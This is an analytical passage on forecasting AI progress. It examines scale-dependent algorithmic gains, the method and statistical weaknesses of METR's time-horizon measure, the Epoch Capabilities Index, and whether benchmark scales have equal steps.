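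Post-training gains may also depend on scale. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) points out that reinforcement learning needs a model that already succeeds some of the time, because otherwise there is nothing to reward, and that small models stop improving much earlier than large ones. Gundlach and colleagues measured how pre-training gains change with compute, but nobody has yet done the same for post-training.

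### If compute growth slows

None of this affects the forecast as long as compute keeps growing on trend, because it makes little difference to the total whether a forecaster credits the gains from scale to algorithms or to hardware. The forecast goes wrong when compute slows. Suppose compute growth falls from half an OOM a year to a quarter. On Aschenbrenner's accounting, four years would then bring three OOMs of effective compute, one from hardware and two from algorithms, instead of four. If all the algorithmic gains depend on scale, those four years would bring only two OOMs.

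It is unclear how close the real world is to that second case. Using figures from an earlier version of the Gundlach paper, Forethought calculates that efficiency doubled about every 7 months as compute grew historically, and would have doubled about every 13 months if training runs had stayed at 10^18 FLOP. Almost all of the slower trend still came from the transformer. Mertens and colleagues attribute 80 to 90% of performance at the frontier to compute and warn that progress there may slow considerably if compute growth does. However, their comparison starts from Meta's Llama 2 70B even though the much larger GPT-4 was already out, so it exaggerates how much compute at the frontier grew.

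Recent history counts against the strictest version of the argument. The best models kept improving after GPT-4 while their training compute grew slowly, which Ho thinks is easier to explain by better data than by scale-dependent algorithms. Developers were also putting more compute into post-training at the time, which makes the evidence harder to interpret, but it suggests that slower growth in the largest training runs needn't stop algorithmic progress.

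If past algorithmic progress came largely from bigger training runs, that would weaken Aschenbrenner's argument for an intelligence explosion more than his forecast for 2027. The explosion involves five orders of magnitude of algorithmic progress in a year, which would leave little time to build more data centres. The pace of past progress would then be a poor guide to what even excellent researchers could find with the same chips. Ho puts the probability of something like five orders of magnitude in a year at about 15%.

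### Uneven steps and a steady total

Even if two innovations dominated past progress, a forecaster can still expect the overall rate to hold. Discoveries are irregular in any field, but forecasting their total effect doesn't require identifying the next one. Ho and colleagues found some support for this when they compared halving times before and after cut-off years between 2016 and 2020. They saw no clear slowdown after the transformer arrived, though they caution that their data could have missed a modest change.

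The reply works better for a decade than for three years. If large steps came at random, once every four years on average, nearly half of all three-year periods would contain none. Scale-dependence makes progress steadier, because a method that improves with compute keeps producing gains for years after its invention, as in the table above. But this steadiness would last only as long as compute kept growing.

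Defenders have a better argument, which is that researchers choose problems to suit the compute they expect to have. Developers who expected larger runs had good reason to look for methods that work well in large runs. With a fixed supply of chips they would look for other methods, and we can't infer from the past record how many they would find. Forethought makes the related point that larger compute budgets may open up kinds of improvement that nobody could have detected in smaller runs, so progress at a fixed but very large amount of compute could be slower or faster than the historical rate.

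## Measuring the length of tasks that AI can complete

Forecasting automated research requires measuring what a finished model can do, as well as the compute and algorithmic efficiency that go into making it. The best-known measure of capability is the time horizon, which METR introduced in March 2025. A model with a 50% time horizon of one hour has a predicted 50% chance of success on tasks that take a human expert an hour.

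### From timed tasks to a trend line

For *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) collected 170 tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each has written instructions and a program that scores the result. The shortest take a few seconds, such as choosing which of four files is a shell script. Looking up a simple fact on Wikipedia takes about a minute, fixing a bug in the input to a molecular simulation takes nine minutes, and writing a script to convert data from one format to another takes just under an hour. One eight-hour task is to make a program for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster by writing code for graphics chips. The longest tasks take about 30 hours.

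The researchers then timed skilled professionals, who had about five years' experience on average, in over 800 attempts totalling 2,529 hours. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts, so if one person took two hours and another took eight, the length is four hours. Where METR had no reliable times, it used an estimate.

According to Tadepalli, the testers earned $50 to $100 an hour, with bonuses for succeeding and for beating everyone else's time, which should keep the times short. But they lacked the background knowledge an employee would have. When METR compared people fixing issues in its own code, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the regular maintainers. METR therefore suggests thinking of a two-hour task as one that a new hire or freelancer could do in two hours.

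Next, METR has the model attempt the same tasks using a scaffold, software that lets it use tools and work through many steps. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes six independent runs per task. Human reviewers check suspicious successes, in case the model earned the score without doing the work.

To turn these results into a horizon, METR fits an S-shaped logistic curve to each model's successes and failures, using the logarithm of human time:

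p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the probability of success on a task of length t, h is the 50% horizon (the task length at which p is one half), and β determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Setting p to 0.8 gives the 80% horizon, h × (1/4)^(1/β). METR chooses the h and β that make the observed results most likely, and gives a task less weight if the set contains many similar ones.

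Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were roughly five times shorter than 50% horizons, which corresponds to a β of about 0.86. For a model with a 50% horizon of one hour, the curve then gives these success rates:

| Human time | Predicted success rate |
|---|---|
| 2.4 minutes | 94% |
| 12 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 50% |
| 5 hours | 20% |
| 25 hours | 6% |

Each fivefold increase in length divides the odds of success by four.

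Finally, METR plots the horizons on a log scale against the models' release dates and draws a straight line through those of the models that led the field when they came out. The slope gives the doubling time. The statisticians Nguyen and Fithian (2026) point out in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that release dates are not used to estimate the horizons. The curve-fitting therefore doesn't force the points onto a straight line. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute that the growth has been exponential.

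### What a two-hour horizon means

The time horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks an AI can complete, expressed as the time a human would need for them. People often mistake it for the length of time an AI can work unattended. AI agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete, so a model with a two-hour horizon may finish a two-hour task in well under an hour. Repetition doesn't make a task longer. METR counts a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could work on them separately.

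A model with a 50% success rate on two-hour tasks may succeed every time on some of them and fail every time on others. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes on METR's original tasks. Among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian found a similar pattern throughout METR's data. All of a model's runs on a task had the same outcome in 83% of cases, compared with the roughly 60% expected if the runs were independent. Retrying a failed task will therefore often not help, and the time a task takes people must miss a good deal of what makes it hard for AI.

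The curve also can't show whether an agent becomes more or less likely to fail as it gets further into a task. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026), a reanalysis of tens of thousands of METR's runs, argues that researchers need repeated runs of the same task to find out.

People who delegate real work to an AI will usually want better than even odds of success, but the measurements are weaker at higher success rates. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours but an 80% horizon of only about 70 minutes, according to a METR note on modelling choices (METR, 2026). If horizons double every 3.6 months, the 80% horizon would take about a year to grow tenfold and reach 12 hours. In a separate note on the measure's limitations, METR (2026) calls the 80% horizon "kind of an afterthought" and adds that nobody can fit a 99% horizon without a much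 larger and better set of tasks. Moss (2026), in *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, puts the error in the 80% horizons at an order of magnitude.

### Results from March 2025 to November 2026

In March 2025, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of around 50 minutes, among the longest of the 13 models that Kwa and colleagues tested. The horizon of leading models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and perhaps faster from 2024.

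In January 2026, METR moved to a larger set of 228 tasks. It added 73, removed 15 and revised 53, and the number lasting eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. Estimates for the same models changed, in some cases considerably:

| Model | 50% horizon, 170 tasks | 50% horizon, 228 tasks | 95% interval, 228 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (November 2023 version) | 8.5 minutes | 3.6 minutes | 1.6 to 7.5 minutes |
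| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 minutes | 60 minutes | 32 to 106 minutes |
| o3 | 94 minutes | 121 minutes | 74 to 201 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 138 minutes | 214 minutes | 117 to 480 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 320 minutes | 170 to 729 minutes |

The line became steeper because the estimates for older models fell and those for newer models rose. The doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days on the old tasks to 131 on the new ones, and the doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89. The doubling time since 2019 stayed at 196 days, but METR reused the old values for the earliest models instead of retesting them. METR thinks the new tasks probably differ slightly in difficulty from the old ones. So the measured growth rate since 2023 rose by about a quarter, mostly because METR had changed the test.

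Claude Opus 4.6 followed a month later, at about 12 hours. Ajeya Cotra, who made the biological anchors forecast and now works at METR, gives a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval is so wide because few tasks were hard enough to show where the model's success rate would drop to half. Cotra (2026) reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the set had 19 software engineering tasks with estimated lengths of over eight hours, and that Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time. In May 2026, when METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the existing tasks.

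METR published a new version of the chart in November 2026, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). It includes tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original set, as well as more open-ended ones. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities continued to improve exponentially, though models did worse at work requiring judgement than at coding. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing the technology publication The Information, reports that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this time horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

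A doubling time of 3.6 months is about 110 days, between METR's January figures for the periods since 2023 and since 2024, so the recent pace seems to have held on the longer tasks. The new level also fits the earlier trend, which would have put a model at about a 40-hour working week by late summer 2026, since going from 12 hours to 40 takes 1.7 doublings, or a little over six months at this pace.

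At these lengths, though, it becomes less clear what the unit means. Cotra points out that several people can't usefully share an hour of debugging, but they can, and normally do, divide up a month-long software project. Few year-long tasks are a single piece of work in the way an hour-long bug fix is. If AIs could divide and coordinate work well enough, a model that reliably completed 80-hour tasks could make progress on projects of any size. Cotra thinks this probably won't fully work, since splitting a six-month project cleanly might itself take two months. To the extent that it does, going from a one-month horizon to a one-year horizon would matter less than it appears to on the chart. One of her colleagues has proposed measuring long tasks by the calendar time a large team would need.

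### Few long tasks and uncertain human times

METR had measured human times for only five of the 31 tasks in the January set that last eight hours or more; the others have estimated lengths. Across the whole set, 29% of tasks lack a valid measured time. METR calculates that about 80% of individual human timings are within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of estimates are within a factor of four.

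These errors tend to inflate the horizons, because some of the tasks with the longest recorded lengths are at the top of the list only because somebody overestimated them, and a model that solves them gets too much credit. To estimate the effect, METR added more random error to the task lengths, measured how much the horizons rose, and extrapolated back to a data set with no error. For Opus 4.6, this reduced the 50% horizon from 12 hours to 7 hours 38 minutes. The method is rough, and METR couldn't rule out any reduction between zero and 60%. A simpler check, treating every task over eight hours as an eight-hour task, lowered recent models' horizons by only 10 to 15%.

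Leaving out failed human attempts biases the result in the other direction, making horizons too short. In the original data, people made 558 attempts at the tasks longer than about a minute, and only 286 succeeded. METR averages only the successful times. If two people finish a task in six hours and a third gives up after ten, the task is probably harder than the six-hour average suggests. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found that taking the failures into account raises horizons by 28 to 47%.

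There are so few long tasks that a handful of them can also change a model's result. About 15% of the tasks are public. Leaving them out moves most models' 50% horizons by no more than 10%, but it cuts Opus 4.6's from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. This drop comes almost entirely from a few research-engineering tasks on which the model did much better than its predecessor. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on the public tasks, and simple checks found no sign of memorisation, so METR treats the high scores as genuine.

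Easy tasks affect the horizon too, and failing them can raise a model's 50% horizon. A steep logistic curve predicts almost no failures on very short tasks, but models do occasionally fail them. The fitted curve then has to be shallower, and a shallower curve may not fall to 50% until much longer tasks. METR tried counting every run on tasks under 15 minutes as a success. This could only improve Opus 4.6's record, yet its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon nearly doubled. Fitting other reasonable curves lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35%. Until March 2026, METR's procedure also mistakenly included a term that made all the curves slightly too shallow, and correcting this reduced recent models' horizons by up to 20%.

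The corrections overlap, so multiplying them together would exaggerate their effect. When METR combined several for Opus 4.6 (only private tasks, an adjustment for errors in task length and a choice of four curves), the 50% horizon was between 5 hours 9 minutes and 5 hours 36 minutes. That is less than half the headline figure and at the bottom of the published interval. METR considers the choice of tasks a larger source of uncertainty than any of these analytical choices.

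### Difficulty between 2 and 30 minutes

METR's method assumes that each doubling of the time a task takes humans makes it harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian tested this with item-response theory, which exam designers use to estimate question difficulty and student ability from the same answers. They estimated the difficulty of the 228 tasks from the results of 26 AIs, and let the effect of each doubling vary.

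Difficulty for AI barely increased with task length between about 2 and 30 minutes, and rose in close to a straight line elsewhere. A 20-minute task, for example, was hardly more difficult than a 3-minute one. Extending the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's chart.

The new curves predicted results on unseen tasks better than the baseline did. The baseline was a variant of METR's method that performed slightly better than the original. Much of the improvement came from models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, mostly from GPT-4's generation. For the strongest models, the old and new curves are nearly the same. The finding therefore mainly changes how to interpret the middle of the historical trend, where an apparent fourfold gain may have been quite small.

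An earlier critique by shash42 (2025), *How to game the METR plot*, argued that the straight-line relationship between length and success looked convincing only for tasks under a minute. *BRIDGE* (2026), by contrast, fitted a straight line to the difficulty of METR's tasks and the logarithm of human time, and the line accounted for 81% of the variation. These findings are compatible because the tasks range from seconds to more than a day, and over so wide a range the overall relationship can be strong even if it is flat in the middle. Nguyen and Fithian agree that human time predicts AI success well over the set as a whole.

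They also plotted the models' estimated abilities without converting them into human time. After rescaling, these abilities matched METR's published horizons almost perfectly, and more closely than Nguyen and Fithian's own horizons did. This is good evidence that the steady trend doesn't depend on using human time as the unit. But a forecaster who sets the threshold for automated research at a month or several years of human work does need the conversion to human time to be accurate. Any such threshold is much longer than the tasks Nguyen and Fithian studied, and they see no reason to assume that the roughly straight relationship will continue beyond those tasks.

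### Uncertain levels and a steadier doubling time

The doubling time is more certain than the horizons. When ErnestScribbler carried the uncertainty about how long tasks take humans through the whole calculation, the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But if METR's human times were systematically too long or too short by as much as individual people differ from one another, every horizon would change by a factor of 2.3.

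Multiplying all the human times by the same factor moves the line on a log plot up or down without changing its slope. A factor of 2.3 is 1.2 doublings, so at 3.6 months per doubling, an error of that size would shift the date at which the trend reaches a given horizon by a little over four months.

Errors that affect only the latest models change the slope, but not by much over a long period. The horizon rose from 3.6 minutes for the November 2023 version of GPT-4 to 12 hours for Opus 4.6, doubling 7.6 times in 27 months, or once every 3.5 months. With METR's adjusted figure of 7 hours 38 minutes for Opus 4.6, it doubled 7.0 times, or once every 3.9 months. Over a short period, the same uncertainty makes a doubling time almost meaningless. Opus 4.5 had a horizon of about five hours, and Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours two and a half months later. That implies a doubling time of two months, but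 the two models' intervals overlap so much that the true figure could be very different.

An error that grows with task length would be more serious. ErnestScribbler suggests that METR may have assigned stronger people to harder tasks, and has asked METR for the data needed to check. If METR did, its estimates for the long tasks are too short, and the horizon has grown faster than the chart shows. Suppose the measured horizon rises from 1 hour to 16 hours in 16 months, doubling every four months. If the people who did the one-hour tasks would have needed 32 hours for the longest ones, the horizon has actually doubled five times, or once every 3.2 months. Overestimating the length of the longest tasks would have the opposite effect. If the 16-hour tasks actually take 8 hours, the horizon has doubled only three times, or once every 5.3 months.

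## Benchmark scores and whether their scales have equal steps

The time horizon is measured in hours, a unit people already understand. Most benchmark scores are only percentages of correct answers, which are hard to extrapolate.

### Floors, ceilings and saturation

MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on subjects from genetics to international law, was useful for about five years. Random guessing gets 25% of the answers right. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that GPT-2 scored 32.4%, GPT-3 scored 43.9% in 2020, and GPT-4 scored 86.4% in 2023. A forecaster who drew a straight line through the last two results would have expected 100% in 2024 and 115% in 2025. GPT-4.1 scored 90.2% in 2025. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so even a model that knew every correct answer wouldn't score much above 93%, and AI companies have stopped reporting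 MMLU results. The benchmark was saturated, meaning the best models scored so high that it no longer distinguished between them.

Benchmarks also fail to measure progress at the bottom of the scale. OpenAI's first two GPT models would both score zero on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, although the second was much more capable than the first. A benchmark therefore measures progress only while models score in the middle of its scale, and Epoch AI finds that benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years.

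Researchers respond by writing harder tests. The best score on Humanity's Last Exam, one successor to MMLU, rose from 13.4% in early 2025 to 44.7% by April 2026. The new test is clearly harder than MMLU, but the percentages alone don't measure how much harder, so nobody can use them to continue MMLU's trend line.

### Joining benchmarks into an index

A capability index gets around this by using models that have taken more than one test. The method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) comes from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. They assume that the score of model m on benchmark b follows the formula

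score(m, b) = σ(α_b(C_m − D_b))

C_m is the model's capability and D_b is the benchmark's difficulty, in the same units. The slope α_b determines how sharply the score rises with capability. It is high if a benchmark's questions are all about equally hard, because a small improvement then lets a model answer many more of them. σ is the logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%.

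For a benchmark with a slope of 1, the formula gives these scores:

| Capability minus difficulty | Score |
|---|---|
| −1 | 27% |
| 0 | 50% |
| 2 | 88% |
| 4 | 98% |

A model scoring 50% is therefore one unit of capability above a model scoring 27%, and a model scoring 88% is two units above the one scoring 50%. Another two units raise the score by only ten percentage points, which is how the formula represents saturation.

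Suppose that one model scores 88% on an old benchmark and 27% on a new one, and that both benchmarks have a slope of 1. The model's capability is two units above the old benchmark's difficulty and one unit below the new one's, so the new benchmark is three units harder. A model that scores 50% on the new benchmark must therefore be three units more capable than one that scores 50% on the old benchmark, even if each was tested on only one of the two.

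Ho and colleagues applied this reasoning to 179 models and 38 benchmarks at once. Using 1,324 scores, about a fifth of the possible combinations, they searched for the capability of each model and the difficulty and slope of each benchmark that best reproduced the scores. They didn't use release dates or training compute, yet the estimated capabilities of the leading models rose in a roughly straight line over time.

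The index's zero and unit are arbitrary. Adding the same amount to every capability and difficulty doesn't change the predicted scores, and neither does doubling all the capabilities and difficulties while halving the slopes. GPT-5 scored 2.65 on the original scale, but Epoch AI has since rescaled the index so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150.

A single number also can't capture differences in what models are good at. Several Claude models did better than the formula predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that uses images. The formula still accounted for 71% of the variation in scores on benchmarks with more than 25 results, and 81% on those with more than 40.

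### Fourteen points a year

Epoch AI dates the index's faster rise from September 2024, when OpenAI released its first reasoning models. It finds a rise of 14 points a year for reasoning models and 6 for models without reasoning. Its earlier analysis divided the record by date instead of by type of model, and found a rise of about 8 points a year before April 2024 and 15 after.

The leading score passed 155 in December 2025 and 162 in June 2026. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra then reached 169, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 on 9 November 2026, as Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief*. Extending the trend fitted to reasoning models up to June gives a leading score of about 168 for that week, with a 90% prediction interval of 164 to 174. Fable 5.2 was at the very top of that interval, and about one model in twenty should score that high by chance. Bogaart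 and colleagues note that the result is a single data point. Epoch AI had also just changed how it calculates the index, which moved the scores of models stronger than GPT-4 by about a point on average.

We can conclude from these figures that AI is now improving more than twice as fast as it did before reasoning models, but only if a one-point gain at 170 represents as much improvement as a one-point gain at 130.

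### Ordinal, interval and ratio scales

Statisticians distinguish scales by which comparisons their numbers support.

| Scale | What its numbers preserve | Example | Claim it would support about AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinal | Order only | Finishing places in a race | This model is better than that one |
| Interval | Order and the size of differences | Degrees Celsius | Models improved more this year than last |
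| Ratio | Order, differences and a true zero | Kelvin | This model is twice as capable as that one |

Going from 10°C to 20°C is the same increase as going from 20°C to 30°C, so Celsius is an interval scale. But 20°C isn't twice as hot as 10°C, because zero on the Celsius scale is only the freezing point of water. On the Kelvin scale, which starts at absolute zero, the two temperatures are 283 and 293, a difference of under 4%.

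In *General capability*, Lewis (2026) argues that existing measures of AI capability can only rank models. Saying that progress has sped up or stalled means comparing the sizes of gains, which requires at least an interval scale, with equal steps. Saying that capability grows exponentially, by a fixed percentage a year, requires a ratio scale.

The percentage of questions answered correctly is a ratio scale for the number of correct answers, but not for ability. If one pupil gets six out of ten mathematics questions right and another gets four, the first has 50% more marks and is probably better at mathematics, but that doesn't mean she is 50% better. The relation between scores and usefulness can also differ by task. An autopilot that is right 99% of the time may be as useless as one that is right 90% of the time, whereas a system that made a scientific breakthrough on 1% of its attempts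 would be extremely valuable.

### Where the index gets its steps

The index is meant to solve this problem. Epoch AI describes its scale as linear, so that in theory a ten-point gain should be equally impressive anywhere on it, but adds that other things people care about may not change linearly with the index score.

Lewis replies that the steps come from the logistic function, which the researchers chose. Benchmark results show that one model scored 27% and another 50%, but the curve makes this gap equal to the gap between 88% and 95%. Intelligence tests are similar. Traditional test designers ranked people by their marks and then spread the ranks over a bell curve, so the gap between IQs of 85 and 100 is by definition equal to the gap between 130 and 145.

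A different curve would give different steps, and it is hard to tell from the data which curve is right. A straight line cut off at 0% and 100% fits the benchmark scores about as well as the logistic curve does. The ends of the curve matter most when a model answers everything correctly. Under the logistic formula, a score of 99% on a benchmark with a slope of 1 puts a model 4.6 units above the benchmark's difficulty, a score of 99.9% puts it 6.9 units above, and a perfect score would imply infinite capability. Whoever calculates the index therefore has to replace 100% with a lower score, and Tim H (2026) reports in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped* that the choice affects the current version of the index.

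Lewis considers the choice of curve a fairly minor problem, because it changes the gaps between particular models more than the overall picture. He is more concerned that the formula gives every benchmark a curve of the same shape and lets only its position and steepness vary. Without that restriction, a statistician can still rank the models but can't say how far apart they are.

One could try to build a better scale. Chess ratings have equal steps in a useful sense, since a player rated 100 points above an opponent has about a 64% chance of winning at any level. If benchmarks had identical slopes, a unit of capability would likewise change the odds of a correct answer by the same factor on every question. But tending to answer the questions on a mathematics benchmark correctly isn't the same thing as being good at mathematics. Chess ratings mostly avoid this problem because being good at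 chess is almost the same thing as tending to win.

### Benchmarks designed around current models

People who write benchmarks aim for questions that some current models can answer and others can't, since a test that all models pass or all models fail is of little use. Benchmarks therefore change along with the models. Lewis explains the danger with a deliberately bad index, a model's place in the ranking of all models so far. The top rank rises by one if a company releases a single greatly improved model, but by a hundred if the company reaches the same level through a hundred small upgrades, which makes progress seem to have exploded.

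The real index is much better than that because it estimates each benchmark's difficulty and slope. But if scores start rising faster, the models may be improving faster, or newer tests may be more sensitive to the same amount of improvement. The formula can separate these explanations only under the assumption that all benchmarks share the same shape of curve.

Lewis suspects that this contributed to the acceleration of 2024. Many new benchmarks appeared around the time of the first reasoning models, and most of them tested mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, the areas where reasoning models are strongest. In Epoch AI's data, he found that the slopes of benchmarks released from 2024 onwards were about 1.5 times as steep as those of earlier ones, or about twice as steep without a term in the calculation that pulls the slopes towards zero. He acknowledges that this is well short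 of proof. The newer tests may be more sensitive, in which case the index has already corrected for the difference. Older tests could also appear less sensitive because most of the models in the data score near the maximum on them.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong signs of acceleration in three of four measures: the index, METR's time horizon and a combination of mathematics tests. The fourth, based on the machine-learning benchmark WeirdML, showed none. Lewis sees WeirdML as a useful check because it is one benchmark rather than a changing collection. Epoch AI suggests instead that WeirdML's unusual rules, which allow five attempts and no outside tools, reward skills that developers haven't been training. Epoch AI also has only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, so its analysis could have missed a change. The three measures that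 did accelerate mainly cover programming and mathematics, so even a real acceleration may not extend to other work.

METR's time horizon uses different tasks and a different unit, but Lewis argues that it may share the same flaw. About the easiest quarter of METR's tasks are single steps that take people seconds, while most of the rest require many steps in a row. A small improvement at each step adds up over a long task, so the longer tasks may be more sensitive to progress. The models' scores began to rise faster at about the point where the models had mastered the short tasks. If Lewis is right, the two measures agree partly because the questions in both became more sensitive at about the same time.

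Short records also make it easy to see a change of pace that isn't there. Ho and colleagues tested a method for detecting accelerations on simulated histories that had none, and it falsely detected one 38% of the time on average. In the real data, the same method found that the pace nearly doubled starting in April 2024. The later comparison of four measures used a different method, testing how well each candidate trend predicted results that weren't used to fit it.

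### A straight line and an exponential from nearly the same data

The index rises in a roughly straight line, while the time horizon doubles every few months. One graph suggests steady improvement and the other an explosion. Yet Ho and colleagues could predict a model's time horizon fairly well from its capability score, with the formula

time horizon in minutes = e^(3.69C − 4.58)

This relationship accounted for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon. Because C is in the exponent, equal additions to capability multiply the horizon by equal factors, and a gain of about five points on the published index corresponds to one doubling. At 14 points a year, the horizon should double every 4.3 months, which matches the 131-day doubling time METR measured for the period since 2023. Lewis concludes that the two graphs show essentially the same trend on different vertical axes.

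He adds that the same thing happens within METR's own results. The share of tasks a model completes rises roughly linearly over time, with a bend in 2024, and each additional 6% corresponds to about one doubling of the horizon. He attributes this to the time people need growing exponentially with difficulty. A child who hasn't memorised the multiplication tables may need minutes for a sum that an adult answers in a second, and the adult might need weeks of study to solve a problem that takes a doctoral student in mathematics an afternoon. Few people would say that mathematical ability differs by the same large factors as these times.

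Lewis's test case is the update from Claude Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6, whose horizons he gives as 293 and 719 minutes. If hours measured capability directly, this update would have added 426 minutes, more than the whole history of computing up to and including Opus 4.5. The same two models look quite different on other axes:

| Vertical axis | Gain from GPT-4 (November 2023) to Opus 4.5 | Gain from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 | Second gain as a share of the first |
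|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes of time horizon | 289 | 426 | 147% |
| Doublings of time horizon | 6.3 | 1.3 | 20% |
| Points on the index | 24 | 5 | 21% |

The confidence interval for Opus 4.6 is very wide, and at the 80% success rate the update added only 40% as much as all earlier progress. But the result doesn't depend on this measurement alone, because Lewis finds the same pattern between Opus 4.1 and Opus 4.5, whose horizons are better measured. Any quantity that keeps doubling shows this pattern, since each doubling adds as much as everything before it.

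METR doesn't equate hours with capability, so it would reject the literal reading too. Lewis replies that people who cite the graph as proof that AI is improving exponentially rely on that reading, whatever cautions they add. To avoid the absurd result, they have to transform the hours, for example by taking logarithms, and the data don't determine which transformation is right. Epoch AI took logarithms of the horizons before looking for an acceleration. If it had used hours, even steady doubling would have counted as an acceleration.

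### Rankings and forecasts that survive

Stretching a scale unevenly doesn't change how models rank on it. Rankings also don't depend much on the statistical method. *Reliable and Efficient Amortized Model-Based Evaluation* (Truong, Tu and colleagues, 2025) compared plain average scores with abilities estimated using a simpler formula related to the ECI's, and both methods ranked the models in the same order when all of them had taken the same test.

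Some evidence of faster progress also depends only on the order of scores. OpenAI's reasoning model o1, released in December 2024, scored 142.7. GPT-4.5, the strongest model without reasoning, was released ten weeks later and scored 137.6. Reasoning models had therefore reached a higher level sooner, regardless of how the scale is spaced. Lewis's point about unequal steps doesn't apply to this comparison, but his point about reasoning tests still does, because a different choice of benchmarks could reverse the order.

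Forecasts of a measured quantity can also be sound without a scale of equal steps. If a trend reaches a time horizon of 160 hours in a certain month, it does so whether the axis shows hours, doublings or index points. The forecaster still has to choose a curve, and a line that is straight on one axis is bent on another, but later measurements can test that choice. Horizons have kept doubling. *AI 2027* claims that about a year separates automated coding from superintelligence, which can also be stated without a scale of capability because it concerns the dates of events.

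Arguments that compare the sizes of improvements are weaker. Aschenbrenner argues from the prospect of another jump as large as the one from GPT-2 to GPT-4, which assumes that the sizes of jumps can be compared. On Ho and colleagues' index, GPT-5 may have improved on GPT-4 by twice as much as GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3, although many people were less impressed by the later jump. The researchers suggest that the releases in between made it less noticeable, or that their estimate is off because they had little early data. Lewis thinks the discrepancy needs no such explanation, because the sizes come from the assumptions of the model behind the index. Either way, a forecaster can't use the index to show that the next jump will be as big as the last one in the sense Aschenbrenner's argument requires.

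A forecast that uses a threshold avoids comparing jumps, but it depends on whether the threshold is right, as Lewis says of Cotra's and Aschenbrenner's forecasts.

### Hours of human work

Defenders of the time horizon can reply that hours have a meaning that index points lack. Epoch AI says that a score on its index is meaningless on its own, so nobody can tell from first principles what a model scoring 200 could do. A horizon of 160 hours refers to tasks that would take a skilled person a month of work. Hours also have a true zero, and employers pay for them. At METR's minimum rate for testers, a one-hour task costs $50, and Lee calculates that a 160-hour task costs $8,000. That difference is large for someone deciding what to delegate, whatever it implies about intelligence.

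Lewis thinks it reasonable to suggest that a system able to do tasks twice as long might be twice as productive, but he doubts that productivity can be read off the graph. A task's length in hours also depends on who does it, and people differ so much in how long they take that an AI could have a horizon a hundred times that of an average expert and still be far from the best human work. As an example, he asks how long an average physicist would have needed to discover general relativity in 1915.

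The reply is strongest on setting the threshold, which is where the argument from trends most needs it. Premise 3 requires a description of what an AI must be able to do before a company can hand over its research, and "projects that take a researcher a month" provides one in a way that "180 on the index" doesn't. That description could still be wrong, and it doesn't show that capability itself is growing exponentially. Lewis would rather rely on economic indicators such as unemployment or what customers will pay for a better model. These respond late and have many other causes, but people already know why a doubling of unemployment would matter.

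## Whether time horizons carry over to real work

Each of METR's tasks comes with self-contained instructions, and a program scores the result. In most jobs, employees work on projects with a history, depend on colleagues, and may not find out for months whether they made a good decision. Anyone who uses the time horizon to forecast automated research (premise 3) has to assume that success on METR's tasks is a reasonable guide to success at this kind of work.

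Critics of that assumption make two claims that are easy to confuse. The first is that AI's time horizon is shorter on real work than on METR's tasks. If it is a tenth as long but doubles equally often, it is 3.3 doublings behind the horizon on METR's tasks. At 3.6 months per doubling, that makes the forecast about a year too early. The second claim is that the horizon grows more slowly on real work, in which case the gap keeps widening and the forecast could be wrong by many years.

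### Witkin's objections and METR's replies

Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph*, published in Transformer, that METR's results are almost no evidence of whether AI will soon replace large numbers of knowledge workers. But the paper he criticises, led by METR's Thomas Kwa, already discusses several of his objections, and researchers have since tested some of the others.

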